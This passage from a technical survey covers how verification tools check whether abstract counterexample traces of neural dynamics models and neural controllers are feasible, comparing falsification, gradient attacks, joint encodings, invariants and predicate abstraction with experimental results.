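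A bouncing ball illustrates the method. It has to reach a small region about 330 units away. A reachability tool could not rule this out, but its bounds showed that the ball would have to bounce exactly five times. Three of 100,000 random simulations reached the region, and running them all took about 21 minutes. S-TaLiRo, a tool that searches over complete runs and scores each by how close it comes to a violation, found none in an hour, while splicing found one in two seconds.

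A larger test used a particle moving across a grid of 625 squares, each with its own equations of motion. For four target squares, splicing took between 0.3 and 8 seconds, compared with 474 to 2,443 seconds for S-TaLiRo. However, the splicing tool enumerated likely mode sequences with some guidance from the user, and its times include only the sequences that led to a violation. The result is still useful for trace checking, where the abstraction supplies the sequence.

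Zutshi and colleagues also tried optimising one segment at a time while holding the others fixed. This keeps each subproblem the same size regardless of the trace's length, but the method needed hundreds or thousands of rounds and took 113 to 1,721 seconds on the same four targets. They suggest it might be useful for longer sequences, which they had not tested.

The later method of Zutshi, Sankaranarayanan and colleagues (2014), in *Multiple Shooting, CEGAR-based Falsification for Hybrid Systems*, needs no gradients or mode sequence. It divides the state space into cells and works as follows:

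1. Sample states in each cell it reaches, starting with the initial ones, and simulate each for a short time. Add an arrow for every pair of cells that a simulation connects.
2. Give each path a cost equal to the sum of the gaps between its simulated segments, and find the cheapest paths to an unsafe cell.
3. Simulate complete runs from the initial cells of those paths. If one reaches the unsafe set, stop.
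4. Otherwise, use smaller cells, restrict the search to the promising regions, and repeat.

They tested it on 21 problems with known violations, with ten attempts at each and a limit of one hour per attempt. It found a violation in all 210 attempts. S-TaLiRo succeeded every time on 13 of the problems, but not on the other eight:

| Problem | Violations in random simulations | S-TaLiRo, successes out of 10 | Multiple shooting, successes out of 10 |
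|---|---|---|---|
| Van der Pol oscillator, fourth property | 11 of 100,000 | 8 | 10 |
| Lorenz system | 36 of 100,000 | 3 | 10 |
| Bouncing ball | 3 of 100,000 | 1 | 10 |
| Particle on a grid, target P | 1 of 100,000 | 3 | 10 |
| Particle on a grid, target Q | 7 of 100,000 | 1 | 10 |
| Particle on a grid, target S | 108 of 100,000 | 3 | 10 |
| Engine idle speed | 70 of 100,000 | 2 | 10 |
| Quadcopter | 40 of 1,000 | 8 | 10 |

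The new tool used four processor threads and S-TaLiRo used one, so some of the difference may come from computing power. None of the systems was a trained network, and the largest had 14 state variables.

The method finds only robust violations, meaning those that remain when the starting state changes slightly. In the running example, the arrow P2→P0 depends on the single state 0.9, which random sampling has no chance of drawing. The method needs 59 samples from a cell to have a 95% chance of finding an arrow that 5% of the cell's states follow.

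Zutshi and colleagues also give an example in which the gaps shrink towards zero although no unsafe run exists. A point moves until it reaches a line, then stops permanently. One segment can end just before the line and the next can start just beyond it, so the gap can be arbitrarily small, but no run crosses the line. The example depends on the sudden stop. Zutshi and colleagues prove that, under suitable refinement, the segments converge to a real run if the end of each segment depends continuously on its start. A ReLU network is continuous, so with closed, bounded cells, the gaps of a spurious trace can't shrink below some positive minimum. But a gradient search doesn't compute that minimum, so it can't use it to prove that a trace is spurious.

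### Running an attack before the verifier

The same kind of search is common in research on adversarial examples, which are inputs changed slightly to make a network give a wrong output. A standard method, projected gradient descent (PGD), starts from a random point in the allowed input region, takes a step in the direction given by the signs of the gradient, and moves the result back into the region if it leaves. Verifiers often try such an attack first, as α,β-CROWN does.

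*CLEVEREST* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) puts the attack inside a refinement loop, extending the neuron-merging approach of Elboher and colleagues. For each merged network, the tool first runs PGD with ten random starts of ten steps each, and it calls the verifier only if PGD finds no counterexample. If PGD does find one, the tool tests it on the original network and refines the merged network if necessary.

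The experiments used 45 aircraft collision-avoidance networks with 310 neurons each, with a limit of three hours per query. On 90 queries about distant aircraft, the complete method solved 62 and the earlier tool 41. On queries both solved, the average time fell from 3,584 to 2,076 seconds. Some of this gain had other causes. The new tool also used attacks to decide how far to merge the network, and the earlier tool had returned wrong results on merged networks in 28 queries. When both tools merged neurons in the same way, adding the attack to the loop raised the number solved from 55 to 62 and gave an average speed-up of 1.64 times.

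The attack took 0.26 seconds on average, and a verifier call about 1,007 seconds. The property held in all 90 queries, so the verifier still had to run at least once for each, but the average number of calls fell from 2.49 to 1.00. The average speed-up was much larger, at 29.5 times, on 900 robustness queries, almost all of which had a real counterexample, and the tool usually didn't need the verifier at all for these.

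The results on the second group are more relevant to trace checking. Much of the time saved on the first group came from quickly finding false counterexamples in merged networks. Trace checking doesn't need that step, because a search of the cell graph already supplies the abstract trace. An attack on the trace runs on the real network, so it saves a solver call only if the trace is feasible. If the trace is spurious, the solver still has to run, but the attack adds little time (0.26 seconds, compared with 1,007 for the solver).

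The loss also has to change. Zhao and colleagues needed an input that violated at least one of several output conditions, so they multiplied the remaining margins, giving a product that is zero as soon as one margin is. A witness run has to satisfy every cell constraint at once, so the trace-following loss adds the squared distances, giving a sum that is zero only if every distance is. Zhao and colleagues also tested networks that made a single decision, so their experiments provide little evidence about gradients through many steps.

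### Recent searches on learned dynamics

In *Optimal Control-Based Falsification of Learnt Dynamics via Neural ODEs and Symbolic Regression*, Kötz, Sjöberg and Åkesson (2026) search for violations in a model learned from experiments. They train a network to predict how fast each state variable changes, then fit a short formula to the network. They use an optimiser to search for inputs that make the formula violate a requirement, treating every state as a free variable and the dynamics as constraints. They start it from a simulated run so that the states are already consistent. They then test the inputs on the original system. If the violation doesn't occur there, they add the new data and train again.

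The test system was a simulated magnet that a neural controller holds above a coil, with at most ten experiments per attempt. The new method found violations of two requirements in all ten attempts, after an average of 3.0 and 2.4 experiments respectively. It found violations of a third requirement in six out of ten attempts. Another tool, FReaK, succeeded on the third requirement in every attempt, but needed more than 160 experiments on average. When the new method needed more than one round, it was usually because the optimiser had failed to converge.

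Optimising directly on the network would have avoided the error from fitting a formula, but Kötz and colleagues expected this to be substantially harder. A run of such a formula may not be a run of the network, so a feasibility check can use the formula only to suggest starting states. Kötz and colleagues also retrain their model when they find a spurious counterexample, because it comes from the model's inaccuracy. If a trace is spurious for a fixed network, the remedy is to use smaller cells instead.

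Changing the network beforehand can also make the search easier. *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning* (2025) reports that gradient-based planning has had limited success, and smooths the loss surface by training the model further on runs perturbed to increase its error. This could also help with feasibility checks, provided that people verify and deploy the retrained network.

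Two papers show that gradients can steer larger world models. *BadWorld* (2026) perturbs a single image so that a visual model's later predictions become unrealistic, without knowing the user's future actions. *Toward Adversarially Robust World Models* (2026) changes an observation so that the model encodes it as a chosen state and predicts from there. Neither attack requires the run to pass through a given sequence of cells, so the results don't show how often a search would find a witness for a trace.

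### What a failed search can still provide

If the search finds a run that follows the trace, the tool can confirm that the trace is feasible by replaying the run through the network, allowing for rounding errors. A failed search doesn't prove that the trace is infeasible, however many restarts it used. For the ten-step trace above, trying 1,000 random starting states without any gradient steps would have a 38% chance of missing every witness.

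The final loss isn't a reliable sign of feasibility either. On the spurious trace P0→P1→P3, the search can reach a loss of 0.0006 at x₀ ≈ 0.2235, just outside the initial cell. On the feasible trace P0→P1→P2→P1→P3, it can stop at a loss of 0.10.

But a near miss can still help decide which traces a solver should try first. In the 2013 grid experiments, mode sequences that led to a violation ended with total gaps below 0.001, while the others ended between 0.5 and 1. A few gradient steps were usually enough to tell them apart. If the graph contains many traces, a tool can send the ones with the smallest loss to the solver first, as long as it doesn't discard the rest.

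Within a single query, the solver can use the near miss to choose which case to try first for each ReLU. After one step of multiple shooting on P0→P1→P2→P1→P3, x₀ was 0.18. The run from there is 0.36, 0.72, 0.56, 0.88, which misses only the last cell, by 0.02. On this run, the second ReLU is inactive in the first two copies of the network and active in the last two. If the solver tries this combination first, a single linear program finds the witness runs that start between 0.18125 and 0.1875. A poor first choice wastes some time but can't make the answer wrong, because the solver must still rule out every other combination before it reports that the trace is spurious.

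## How does the cost grow with the length of the trace?

The number of constraints grows in proportion to the trace's horizon k, and the number of combinations of active and inactive ReLUs may grow exponentially with k. A tool can avoid searching through those combinations by storing a set of states after each step, but the error in these sets then compounds. Most methods for long traces compromise between searching more cases and accepting looser sets.

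### Constraints, pieces and errors

Solvers can usually handle the extra constraints, but a model with n ReLUs has up to 2^(kn) patterns of active and inactive ReLUs over k steps.

In the running example, only one ReLU per copy can switch, but every possible pattern occurs. Over [0, 1], f rises from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0. Applying f twice gives a function that rises and falls twice, and applying it k times gives one with 2ᵏ linear pieces, with slopes of 2ᵏ and −2ᵏ. The starting states that end in the unsafe range [0.9, 1] form 2ᵏ⁻¹ separate intervals of width 0.1/2ᵏ⁻¹, one around each peak.

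| Steps | Linear pieces | Intervals that end in [0.9, 1] | Width of each interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 0.1 |
| 3 | 8 | 4 | 0.025 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 512 | about 0.0002 |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 524,288 | about 0.0000002 |

The total width of the intervals is always 0.1, so a random start in [0, 1] has a 10% chance of ending in the unsafe range at any horizon. Random testing is therefore no worse at finding *some* unsafe run as the horizon grows, but a solver that treats the pieces one by one needs far more computation. The example is extreme because f doubles distances and folds the interval at every step. A model of a heavily damped system pulls states together, and most of its patterns may never occur.

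Storing a box after each step keeps the number of pieces from growing but lets errors compound. In the earlier model that maps (p, q) to (p + q, p − q), with both variables starting in [0, 1], the box doubles in width at every step, while the true range doubles only every two steps. After ten steps the box is 1,024 wide and the true range is 32 wide. After twenty steps the box is 1,024 times as wide as the true range.

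The cells of a trace limit this error, but a box that fills its cell retains no information from the earlier steps.

### Why one trace can be easier than the whole problem

Suppose a query has horizon 10 and constrains only the two ends, P0 and P3. The first two copies of the network are linear, because x₀ is at most 0.2 and x₁ is at most 0.4. The other eight can each switch, which gives 256 possible patterns. Runs from P0 produce 205 of these, and 102 separate intervals of P0 lead to the unsafe cell.

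The ten-step trace from the previous section stays in P0 until step 7 and then visits P1, P1 and P3. Only the last copy can switch, because its input lies in [0.4, 0.6]. Two linear programs decide the query, and the witness runs start in just one of the 102 intervals.

Other traces leave more cases open. If a trace starts in P0 and then alternates between P1 and P2, a run that follows it can be on either side of the switching point, 0.5, at every second visit to P1. The number of patterns that runs can follow therefore doubles every four steps. At 40 steps there are 1,024 patterns, still far fewer than the roughly one trillion pieces of f applied 40 times.

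The saving applies to each trace, and the CEGAR loop may have to check many traces. The graph in the example has 1,597 traces of horizon 10 from P0 to P3, including those that also pass through P3 earlier. If the loop had to refute most of them one at a time, the number of queries would exceed the number of patterns in the single query with free intermediate states. Checking individual traces works best when each refutation also rules out many others, or when the loop soon finds a feasible trace.

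### Joint encoding, one-step sets and a mixture of the two

The OVERT experiments of Sidrane and colleagues compare these options on systems with known equations and a neural controller. Their tool can compute reachable sets one step at a time, with a joint encoding, or with a mixture of the two. The mixture computes one-step boxes for most steps and a joint box at a few chosen steps, then continues from each joint box.

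Computing a box takes two optimisation problems per state variable, one to minimise it and one to maximise it. The feasibility query requires no boxes, only a yes-or-no answer.

On the pendulum problem, one-step sets were fast to compute but too loose to prove the limit on the angle for 25 steps. The mixture, with joint boxes at steps 10, 20 and 25, proved it. For a second controller with twice as many neurons, the one-step calculation took less than four minutes and the mixture just under twelve, and again only the mixture gave a proof.

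Sidrane and colleagues also ran, with a limit of 12 hours, the solver dReal and the tool NNV, which computes reachable sets. Besides the pendulum, the table covers a cart on a spring that a rotating weight has to steady.

| Method | Pendulum, 25 steps | Cart, 15 steps |
|---|---|---|
| dReal, feasibility query | no answer | proved in 12,655 s |
| NNV, reachable sets | finished in 483 s, too loose to prove | no answer |
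| OVERT, mixture | proved in 99 s | proved in 232 s |
| OVERT, feasibility query | proved in 77 s | proved in 79 s |

NNV failed on the pendulum and the cart for different reasons. On the pendulum, its sets were up to three or four orders of magnitude larger than OVERT's over the first 20 steps. On the cart, it was tracking nearly two million polytopes by step 8 because the ReLUs kept dividing its sets. The comparison isn't entirely even, because dReal needed a wrapper to express the problem and NNV needed added support for discrete time steps.

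The 77 seconds cover all 25 queries, one for each horizon. The controller has 50 ReLUs, so the last query contains 25 copies of each, 1,250 in total, as well as the piecewise-linear bounds on the physics.

On a version of the cart problem with three layers of 100 neurons, the mixture took more than 18 hours and the feasibility queries took less than nine minutes. Sidrane and colleagues suspect that wide layers make the optimisation problems especially hard. They recommend the feasibility query whenever the sets themselves aren't needed, which is the case for a trace check.

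The horizon alone does not predict the running time well. An adaptive cruise control problem with 55 steps and six state variables took only 1.24 times as long as the 25-step pendulum problem with two state variables and the larger controller. The joint boxes improved the bounds only modestly on the cruise control problem, which Sidrane and colleagues attribute to the system itself. In their experiments, binary variables from the network slowed the solver much more than those from the physics. The solver may therefore be slow on neural dynamics models, in which a network computes the whole step.

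### A slow car that drifts into a collision

One-step abstraction can fail badly, as in the emergency braking experiments of Cai and colleagues. A car approaches a stopped vehicle, and a controller with a convolutional network sets the brakes based on a generated camera image. A grid divides the car's possible distances and speeds into 10,000 cells, each covering 0.6 m and 0.3 m/s, and a control step lasts 0.05 seconds. A cell is safe if no car that starts in it reaches the stopped vehicle before stopping.

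In the cell with the greatest distance and the lowest speed, a car is at least 59.4 m from the obstacle and moves at no more than 0.3 m/s, so it covers at most 0.015 m in one step. However, a car at the near edge of the cell can cross into the next one, so the graph has an arrow between them. The next step starts from the whole new cell, including its near edge, so there is another arrow to the cell after that. In this way the abstract car moves a full cell per step and reaches the obstacle after 99 steps.

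This trace is spurious. At that speed, a real car covers at most 1.485 m in 99 steps, but the trace requires at least 58.8 m. Even the first two steps are impossible together, because the car would have to cross a 0.6 m cell while moving at most 0.03 m. A check could prove the trace spurious without analysing the image generator or the controller, since the cells already limit the speed and the equation for distance is linear.

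Shorter cells wouldn't stop the drift, because they also have near edges, but dividing the cells by speed might. The abstraction discards information about braking as well as position, so a car that has just slowed down is again treated as moving at up to 0.3 m/s.

Cai and colleagues unrolled two or three steps into one network before returning to the grid, which reduced the error without checking individual traces. The tool still has to compute the sets for the steps in between, or it could miss a collision there. They used α,β-CROWN to bound the states after the unrolled steps, then worked backwards through the graph to find the cells that can't lead to a collision. Simulations had found unsafe runs from 3,463 cells, so at most 6,537 could be safe.

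With one step, the method proved none of them safe. With two steps it proved 384, and with three it proved 2,669, which left 3,868 undecided. Two steps were enough for the slow, distant car, presumably because two steps of braking bring every car in that cell to a stop. Analyzing more than three unrolled steps took too long to be practical.

Cai and colleagues then made the controller act less often. At 10 and 5 decisions per second instead of 20, it drove slightly worse, and simulations found 1.7% and 4.4% more unsafe cells. But the method could prove many more cells safe. Sorting the results by the time that passes between returns to the grid shows why:

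| Time between returns to the grid | Decisions per second | Steps unrolled | Cells proved safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 s | 20 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.1 s | 20 | 2 | 384 |
| 0.1 s | 10 | 1 | 390 |
| 0.15 s | 20 | 3 | 2,669 |
| 0.2 s | 10 | 2 | 2,892 |
| 0.2 s | 5 | 1 | 2,859 |
| 0.3 s | 10 | 3 | 5,739 |
| 0.4 s | 5 | 2 | 5,883 |
| 0.6 s | 5 | 3 | 6,035 |

(An appendix to the paper swaps the labels for 5 and 20 decisions per second. The table here follows the main text.)

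The number of proofs seems to depend mainly on how far the car moves before the tool returns to the grid, and much less on how many copies of the network the tool unrolls. Two copies at 20 decisions per second do about as well as one copy at 10. At 5 decisions per second, three steps left only 3.5% of the cells undecided.

A neural dynamics model could similarly be trained to predict further ahead, so that a trace covers the same time in fewer steps. But that would be a different network, and a proof about it wouldn't apply to the original. The new network could also miss an unsafe state between two predictions.

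The same paper's other case study, the taxiing aircraft, has a smaller network, which the tool could analyse exactly. Starting from one cell, the earlier method gave 55 reachable cells after two steps. Exact analysis of one step at a time gave 40, and unrolling both steps gave 25. When Cai and colleagues followed a large set of starting positions until the reachable set stopped changing, the three methods ended with 661, 383 and 240 cells. With cells twice as large in each direction, only the two-step method could prove that the aircraft stays on the taxiway.

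The extra step greatly increased the computing time for exact analysis but had a smaller effect on bound propagation. The table gives the total time over all cells. Cai and colleagues added up these times across different machines, so the totals are only a rough guide.

| Steps unrolled | Taxiing, exact analysis | Braking, convolutional controller | Braking, transformer controller |
|---|---|---|---|
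| 1 | 51 h | 125 h | 2,631 h |
| 2 | 3,955 h | 169 h | 3,113 h |
| 3 | not run | 374 h | 3,609 h |

The second step multiplied the average analysis time per cell for the taxiing aircraft by 77, from about 11 seconds to more than 14 minutes. For the braking car, it increased the time by 35% with the convolutional controller and 18% with the transformer. The aircraft's second step added two latent variables, and exact analysis has to divide the resulting space into linear regions. Bound propagation doesn't have to do this, but its looser bounds may leave more cells undecided.

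A trace check doesn't have to cover every cell, so it can use more steps than these experiments could. At 14 minutes per query, a tool could check about 100 traces a day on one machine.

### Prefixes, stored bounds and resets

Checking a trace's prefixes first may refute it early, but the extra queries add time, and how much depends on how fast the solving time grows with length. If each added step doubles the solving time, the shorter queries together take less time than the last one, so checking every prefix at most doubles the total. If the solving time grows only in proportion to length, checking all 25 prefixes of a 25-step trace takes 13 times as long as the last query alone, while checking every fifth prefix takes three times as long.

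A tool can also reuse much of its work from one prefix on the next. OVERT computes one-step boxes, builds bounds on the physics from them, and reuses both in every longer query. The boxes may be too loose to prove anything, but the query still links all the steps, so the looseness doesn't accumulate in the same way.

For a neural dynamics model, the corresponding information is which ReLUs are stable in each copy. If the tool derived these facts only from the initial set and the cells of a prefix, they hold for every trace that begins with that prefix. Facts that depend on the final state being unsafe don't carry over, because a longer trace doesn't require its intermediate states to be unsafe.

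When the joint query becomes too large, the tool can compute an explicit set at some step and start a new query from that set. This replaces one long query with several short ones. A 25-step trace might become two queries of ten steps and one of five, as in OVERT's pendulum calculation.

The error a reset adds depends on the step at which it happens. In the model that maps (p, q) to (p + q, p − q), resetting after every second step gives the exact range, while resetting after every step gives a box 32 times too wide after ten steps. A reset usually adds little error where the true set is close to a box, or where the trace passes through a narrow cell that limits the error.

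As with any over-approximation, a "no" after a reset still proves that the trace is spurious, but a "yes" is provisional until the tool either finds a run from the initial set to the solver's starting state or solves the longer query.

Sidrane and colleagues describe a version of their feasibility query with such resets, but didn't need it in their experiments because the full queries were fast enough. It is therefore unknown how much time this version would save on longer problems.

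### Proving an invariant instead of unrolling

An invariant is a condition that holds at the start and that every step preserves. If a tool can prove both, the condition holds after any number of steps, and the proof needs only one copy of the network.

*Verifying Recurrent Neural Networks using Invariant Inference* (Jacoby, Barrett and Katz, 2020) applies this idea to recurrent networks, whose hidden state plays the same role as the state of a dynamics model. It replaces the hidden state's values with ordinary inputs and adds the time t as another input. The invariant then limits each of these values by a bound that can grow with t.

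In their small example, the network stores one value, which starts at 0. At each step it adds an input between −3 and 3 and sets any negative result to zero. The task is to prove that the output stays below 16 for five steps. The proposed invariant is that the stored value at step t is at most 3(t − 1):

1. At t = 1 the bound is 0, which is the starting value.
2. If the stored value is at most 3(t − 1), the next one is at most 3(t − 1) + 3 = 3t, so the bound also holds at the next step.
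3. The output at step t is therefore at most 3t, which is 15 at step 5.

A verifier checks the second and third claims on a single copy. The tool loosens the bound if the second claim fails and tightens it if the third fails. With several stored values, changing one bound can invalidate the proof of another, so Jacoby and colleagues use a mixed-integer program to choose the bounds together.

The drifting car has an invariant of the same kind. As long as the trace keeps the speed at or below 0.3 m/s, the distance after t steps is at least 59.4 − 0.015t metres. Each step reduces the distance by at most 0.015 m, so if the bound holds at one step, it also holds at the next. This proof is the same length for 99 steps as for two, and it shows that the car is still more than 57 m from the obstacle after 99 steps.

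On one small speaker-recognition network, Jacoby and colleagues solved a query with 180 steps in 2.5 seconds, while a tool based on unrolling had no answer after 24 hours. They then ran 2,850 queries on six larger networks of about 220 neurons, with horizons from 2 to 20. Their tool finished every query, with a median time of about 5 seconds, and proved 1,919 of them. The other 931 were inconclusive. Either the network violated the property or the tool needed a better invariant, and the method doesn't distinguish these cases.

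The tool generally proved fewer queries at longer horizons, even though the network in each query stayed the same size. The bounds grow steadily with t, but the stored values usually don't, so the gap between them widens. An invariant therefore avoids the growth in the number of cases, but the error can still grow.

This approach suits traces that repeat a cell or follow a regular pattern. If a trace enters a different kind of region at every step, a single condition may be hard to find. It might then be better to use an invariant for one long stretch and a joint encoding for the rest. An invariant that holds for every run and excludes the unsafe set would prove the whole network safe and end the CEGAR loop. The running example has no such invariant because it's unsafe.

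### Horizons in the 2026 competition

Recent results from the annual ARCH-COMP competition indicate the horizons that tools can handle when a neural network controls a system with known equations. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes results from four tools on 12 benchmarks, most of which run for 10 to 50 control steps. The tools mostly carry sets forward from step to step, but they use curved or many-sided sets that preserve more of the links between variables than boxes do.

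| Benchmark | State variables | Control steps | Results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Double pendulum, less robust controller | 4 | 20 | CROWN-Reach proved it in 67 s and JuliaReach in 825 s; CORA couldn't decide |
| Robot avoiding an obstacle, standard controller | 4 | 30 | CROWN-Reach proved it in 135 s and CORA in 412 s; JuliaReach couldn't |
| Spacecraft docking | 4 | 40 | CORA and JuliaReach couldn't decide |
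| Unicycle reaching a goal | 4 | 50 | Three tools proved it in 7 to 11 s |
| Quadrotor | 12 | 50 | CORA proved it in 33 s and CROWN-Reach in 3,466 s; JuliaReach couldn't decide |
| Pole balanced on a cart | 4 | 500 | CORA proved it in 227 s, but only for a smaller initial set |

The 500-step benchmark is the outlier. CORA succeeded only after shrinking the initial set to 40% of its length in each of four dimensions, which leaves less than 3% of its volume. Sasaki and colleagues suggest that the frequent control steps make the tools' sets too loose, much as frequent returns to the grid did for the braking car. They attribute the docking problem's difficulty to its nonlinear safety condition instead.

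Below 500 steps, the number of steps is a poor predictor of difficulty. All three tools that proved the 50-step unicycle did so in seconds, while one tool failed on the 20-step double pendulum and another took almost 14 minutes. CROWN-Reach had to divide the pendulum's initial set into 225 pieces, and the quadrotor's into 1,024.

How the network is trained can matter more than the horizon. The robot benchmark has a second controller of the same size, trained to be robust to uncertainty about the state. With this controller, CORA's time for the same 30 steps fell from 412 seconds to 2.3 seconds. JuliaReach verified it in about 8 seconds but couldn't verify the standard controller.

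These networks are small, with no more than a thousand neurons and five hidden layers, and the tools could solve essentially the same problems as in 2025. The benchmarks also use known equations for the physics. A learned dynamics model would add another network to every step, so the competition's horizons don't show how many steps the tools could handle with such a model.

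## Can the whole-path check be avoided?

A whole-path query needs one copy of the network for every step, which is the main reason long traces are hard to check. Work on neural policies avoids such queries by testing a single candidate run and refining the abstraction whenever that run fails. A feasible trace can fail this test, but repeating this process still leads to the right answer if the system has finitely many states. Neural dynamics models usually have continuous states, so this guarantee does not apply to them. Checking short pieces of a trace also works for these models, and it can rule out many traces at once.

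### One candidate run instead of n copies

*Neural Policy Safety Verification via Predicate Abstraction* (Vinzent, Sharma and Hoffmann, 2023) verifies networks that choose actions in planning problems, such as stacking blocks. The states are bounded integers. The network only picks the action, while explicit rules determine when an action is possible and which outcomes it can have.

Their method, policy predicate abstraction, groups states by which of a list of conditions (predicates) they satisfy, such as x ≤ 3. The graph has an arrow from cell A to cell B if, in at least one state of A, the network picks an action that can lead to B. Each arrow takes a solver query with one copy of the network. When the search finds a path to an unsafe cell, the tool checks it as follows:

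1. Keep the first cell and the sequence of actions and outcomes, and drop the cells in between.
2. Ask the SMT solver Z3, without the network, whether the rules allow this sequence to lead from a start state to an unsafe one. The tool tests longer and longer prefixes, and if one is impossible, the path is spurious.
3. Otherwise, take the concrete run that Z3 returns and evaluate the network in each of its states.
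4. If the network picks the required action every time, the policy is unsafe. If it picks a different action at some step, refine the abstraction and search again.

Step 3 evaluates the network only n times for a path of n steps, but it tests a single run, and another run with the same actions might have succeeded.

Suppose a robot stands on one of ten squares, numbered 0 to 9. It starts on square 0, 1 or 2, and squares 6 to 9 are unsafe. It can wait or advance three squares. The policy, which a network with two ReLUs can compute, advances from square x if |x − 3.5| > 1, so it waits on squares 3 and 4 and advances on 0, 1, 2 and 5. If the squares are grouped into the cells 0–2, 3–5 and 6–9, the graph contains the path "advance, advance" from the first cell to the last.

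When the query leaves out the network, all three starting squares allow this sequence. If Z3 returns the run 0→3→6, it fails the test because the policy waits on square 3. But the abstract path is feasible, since the policy follows 2→5→8. A query with two copies of the network would have found that run immediately.

The tool instead adds predicates that separate square 3 from square 5, where the policy does advance, and traces the distinction back to the starting squares. The cells are now 0–1, 2, 3–4, 5 and 6–9. The only path to the unsafe cell starts on square 2, so Z3 has to return 2→5→8, and the test succeeds.

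### Why the loop still reaches the right answer

Rejecting a feasible path takes extra time but can't produce a wrong verdict, because the tool splits cells instead of deleting the path. Alur, Dang and Ivančić's method for hybrid systems tolerates mistaken rejections for the same reason.

Vinzent and colleagues also prove that the loop ends. Each arrow of the abstract path has a witness, a state in which the network takes the required action. After a failed test, the refinement does at least one of two things:

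- It separates the state where one witness's step ends from the witness for the next arrow. In the example, the first step can end on square 3, while the witness for the second arrow is square 5.
- It separates the start of the failed run from the witness for the first arrow.

In both cases, the refinement separates two states that shared a cell. A system with N states allows at most N − 1 such refinements, or nine for the ten squares. If the loop made all of them, every cell would hold one state and every arrow would be a real step, so any path in the graph would be a real run. Each path would then have only one candidate, so the single-candidate test would be exact.

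This bound guarantees that the loop ends but gives little idea of when, because the number of states grows exponentially with the number of variables. In the experiments, the loop took 3 to 72 iterations on the policies it decided.

### Results on planning problems

The experiments covered 27 policies, each with two hidden layers of 16, 32 or 64 neurons. Some policies had to stack blocks without putting too many on the table, others had to solve a sliding-tile puzzle while avoiding certain positions, and the rest had to deliver packages by truck across a bridge with limited capacity. With a limit of 12 hours per policy, the tool proved 14 policies safe, found 6 unsafe and left 7 undecided.

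Vinzent and colleagues compared it with six methods in nuXmv, a general-purpose model checker, after translating the networks into nuXmv's input language. None of the six proved any policy safe, although all except bounded model checking can prove safety in principle.

The results on the unsafe policies were mixed. The fastest nuXmv method was always a form of bounded model checking, which adds a copy of the network to the query for each step.

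| Problem | Neurons per layer | Steps to the unsafe state | Predicate abstraction | Fastest nuXmv method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8-puzzle, ignoring costs | 16 | 2 | 281 s | 17 s |
| 8 blocks, cost-aware | 16 | 2 | 169 s | 8 s |
| 8-puzzle, cost-aware | 16 | 4 | 8,039 s | 811 s |
| Transport | 16 | 1 | 1.3 s | 246 s |
| Transport | 32 | 1 | 64 s | 1,500 s |
| Transport | 64 | 1 | 1.4 s | 16 s |

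The whole-path approach was 10 to 22 times faster on the puzzles and blocks but 11 to 190 times slower on the transport problems.

These paths are short. The four-step path belongs to a policy with 32 ReLUs, so its whole-path query contains 128 ReLUs, about a tenth as many as the controller contributed to OVERT's 25-step pendulum query. The experiments also didn't include a whole-path query in a solver built for neural networks, such as Marabou, which Vinzent and colleagues used for the arrows. They therefore show that predicate abstraction can prove policies safe where general-purpose tools fail, but not that it succeeds because it skips the whole-path check.

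The iteration counts roughly indicate how much work the incomplete test adds. On the policies that turned out to be safe, about a quarter of the iterations followed a failed candidate run, compared with two-thirds on the unsafe ones. For the transport policy with 32 neurons per layer, 20 of 22 iterations did, although the unsafe path had only one step. Vinzent and colleagues suspect that the tool was searching for the right start state. A complete check of a one-step path needs only one copy of the network, the same as the check for an arrow, so it would probably have saved most of those iterations.

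The network itself is still hard to analyze even when the tool avoids checking the whole path. The tool decided all nine policies with 16 neurons per layer, but only 11 of the 18 larger ones. On three of the undecided policies with 64 neurons per layer, it completed at most six iterations in 12 hours.

The graph can require a great many arrow queries, and their difficulty depends on the cells. *Neural Network Action Policy Verification via Predicate Abstraction* (Vinzent, Steinmetz and Hoffmann, 2022) introduced the abstraction with hand-chosen predicates. Using few predicates made each cell cover a large region and slowed the solver on every arrow, while using many made the number of cells grow rapidly. The 2023 tool reduces the work by stopping at the first unsafe path and steering the search towards cells that resemble the unsafe ones. It solved seven fewer policies without this steering.

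### Follow-up work from 2024 to 2026

A policy can count as safe because it gets stuck. In the 2023 experiments, the network could pick an action that the rules didn't allow, which ended the run. *Neural Action Policy Safety Verification* (Vinzent and Hoffmann, 2024) restricted the same policies to allowed actions. Both puzzle policies that the 2023 tool had proved safe then turned out to be unsafe. The restriction complicates every arrow query, because the network's choice now depends on which other actions are allowed. A direct encoding failed on all but the smallest problems, and simplifying it made the tool up to a thousand times faster.

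Jain, Cascioli and colleagues, in *Safety Verification of Tree-Ensemble Policies via Predicate Abstraction*, replaced the neural networks with sums of decision trees, and Marabou with a solver designed for trees. The tree policies were typically orders of magnitude faster to verify than the networks they imitated, and performed similarly on the task. Jain and colleagues also applied the abstraction to real-valued states for the first time, without changing it, using a small robot that has to avoid walls.

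The most recent version brings back queries about sequences of decisions. *Probabilistic Safety Verification of Neural Policies via Predicate Abstraction* (Vinzent, Hermanns and Hoffmann, 2026) checks whether the probability of reaching an unsafe state can exceed a limit. A single path is often too unlikely to exceed it, so a counterexample may need several. For example, two paths with a probability of 6% each together exceed a 10% limit, but only if both are possible from the same start state. The tool therefore uses a solver to check whether there is a start state from which the network's decisions allow all the paths in a set.

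It completed the analysis on 16 of 32 problem instances. On six instances, it spent more than half its time analysing counterexamples, often because there were so many paths. On the transport problems, nearly all of the counterexample analysis time went into checking individual paths against the policy. The proof that the loop ends still relies on a finite set of states, and Vinzent and colleagues leave continuous states to future work.

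### Without known rules

Policy predicate abstraction needs both a formal model of the decision problem and access to the network. *A Review of Validation and Verification of Neural Network-based Policies* (2023) lists this requirement among the limitations of the 2022 version. If Z3 is given a planning problem without the network, it still has the rules for moving blocks or tiles, which it can use to refute an impossible sequence or produce a run for the network to follow.

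In a neural dynamics model, the network is the transition rule. If the first check leaves out the network to save computation, its query contains only a list of cells, and any choice of one state from each cell satisfies it. The check therefore can't rule out any trace, and the "run" it returns is a set of unrelated states.

The check is still somewhat useful if the model includes known equations, as with the slow car in the braking experiments. For example, a model of a cart might compute position exactly from speed and use a network only to predict the next speed.

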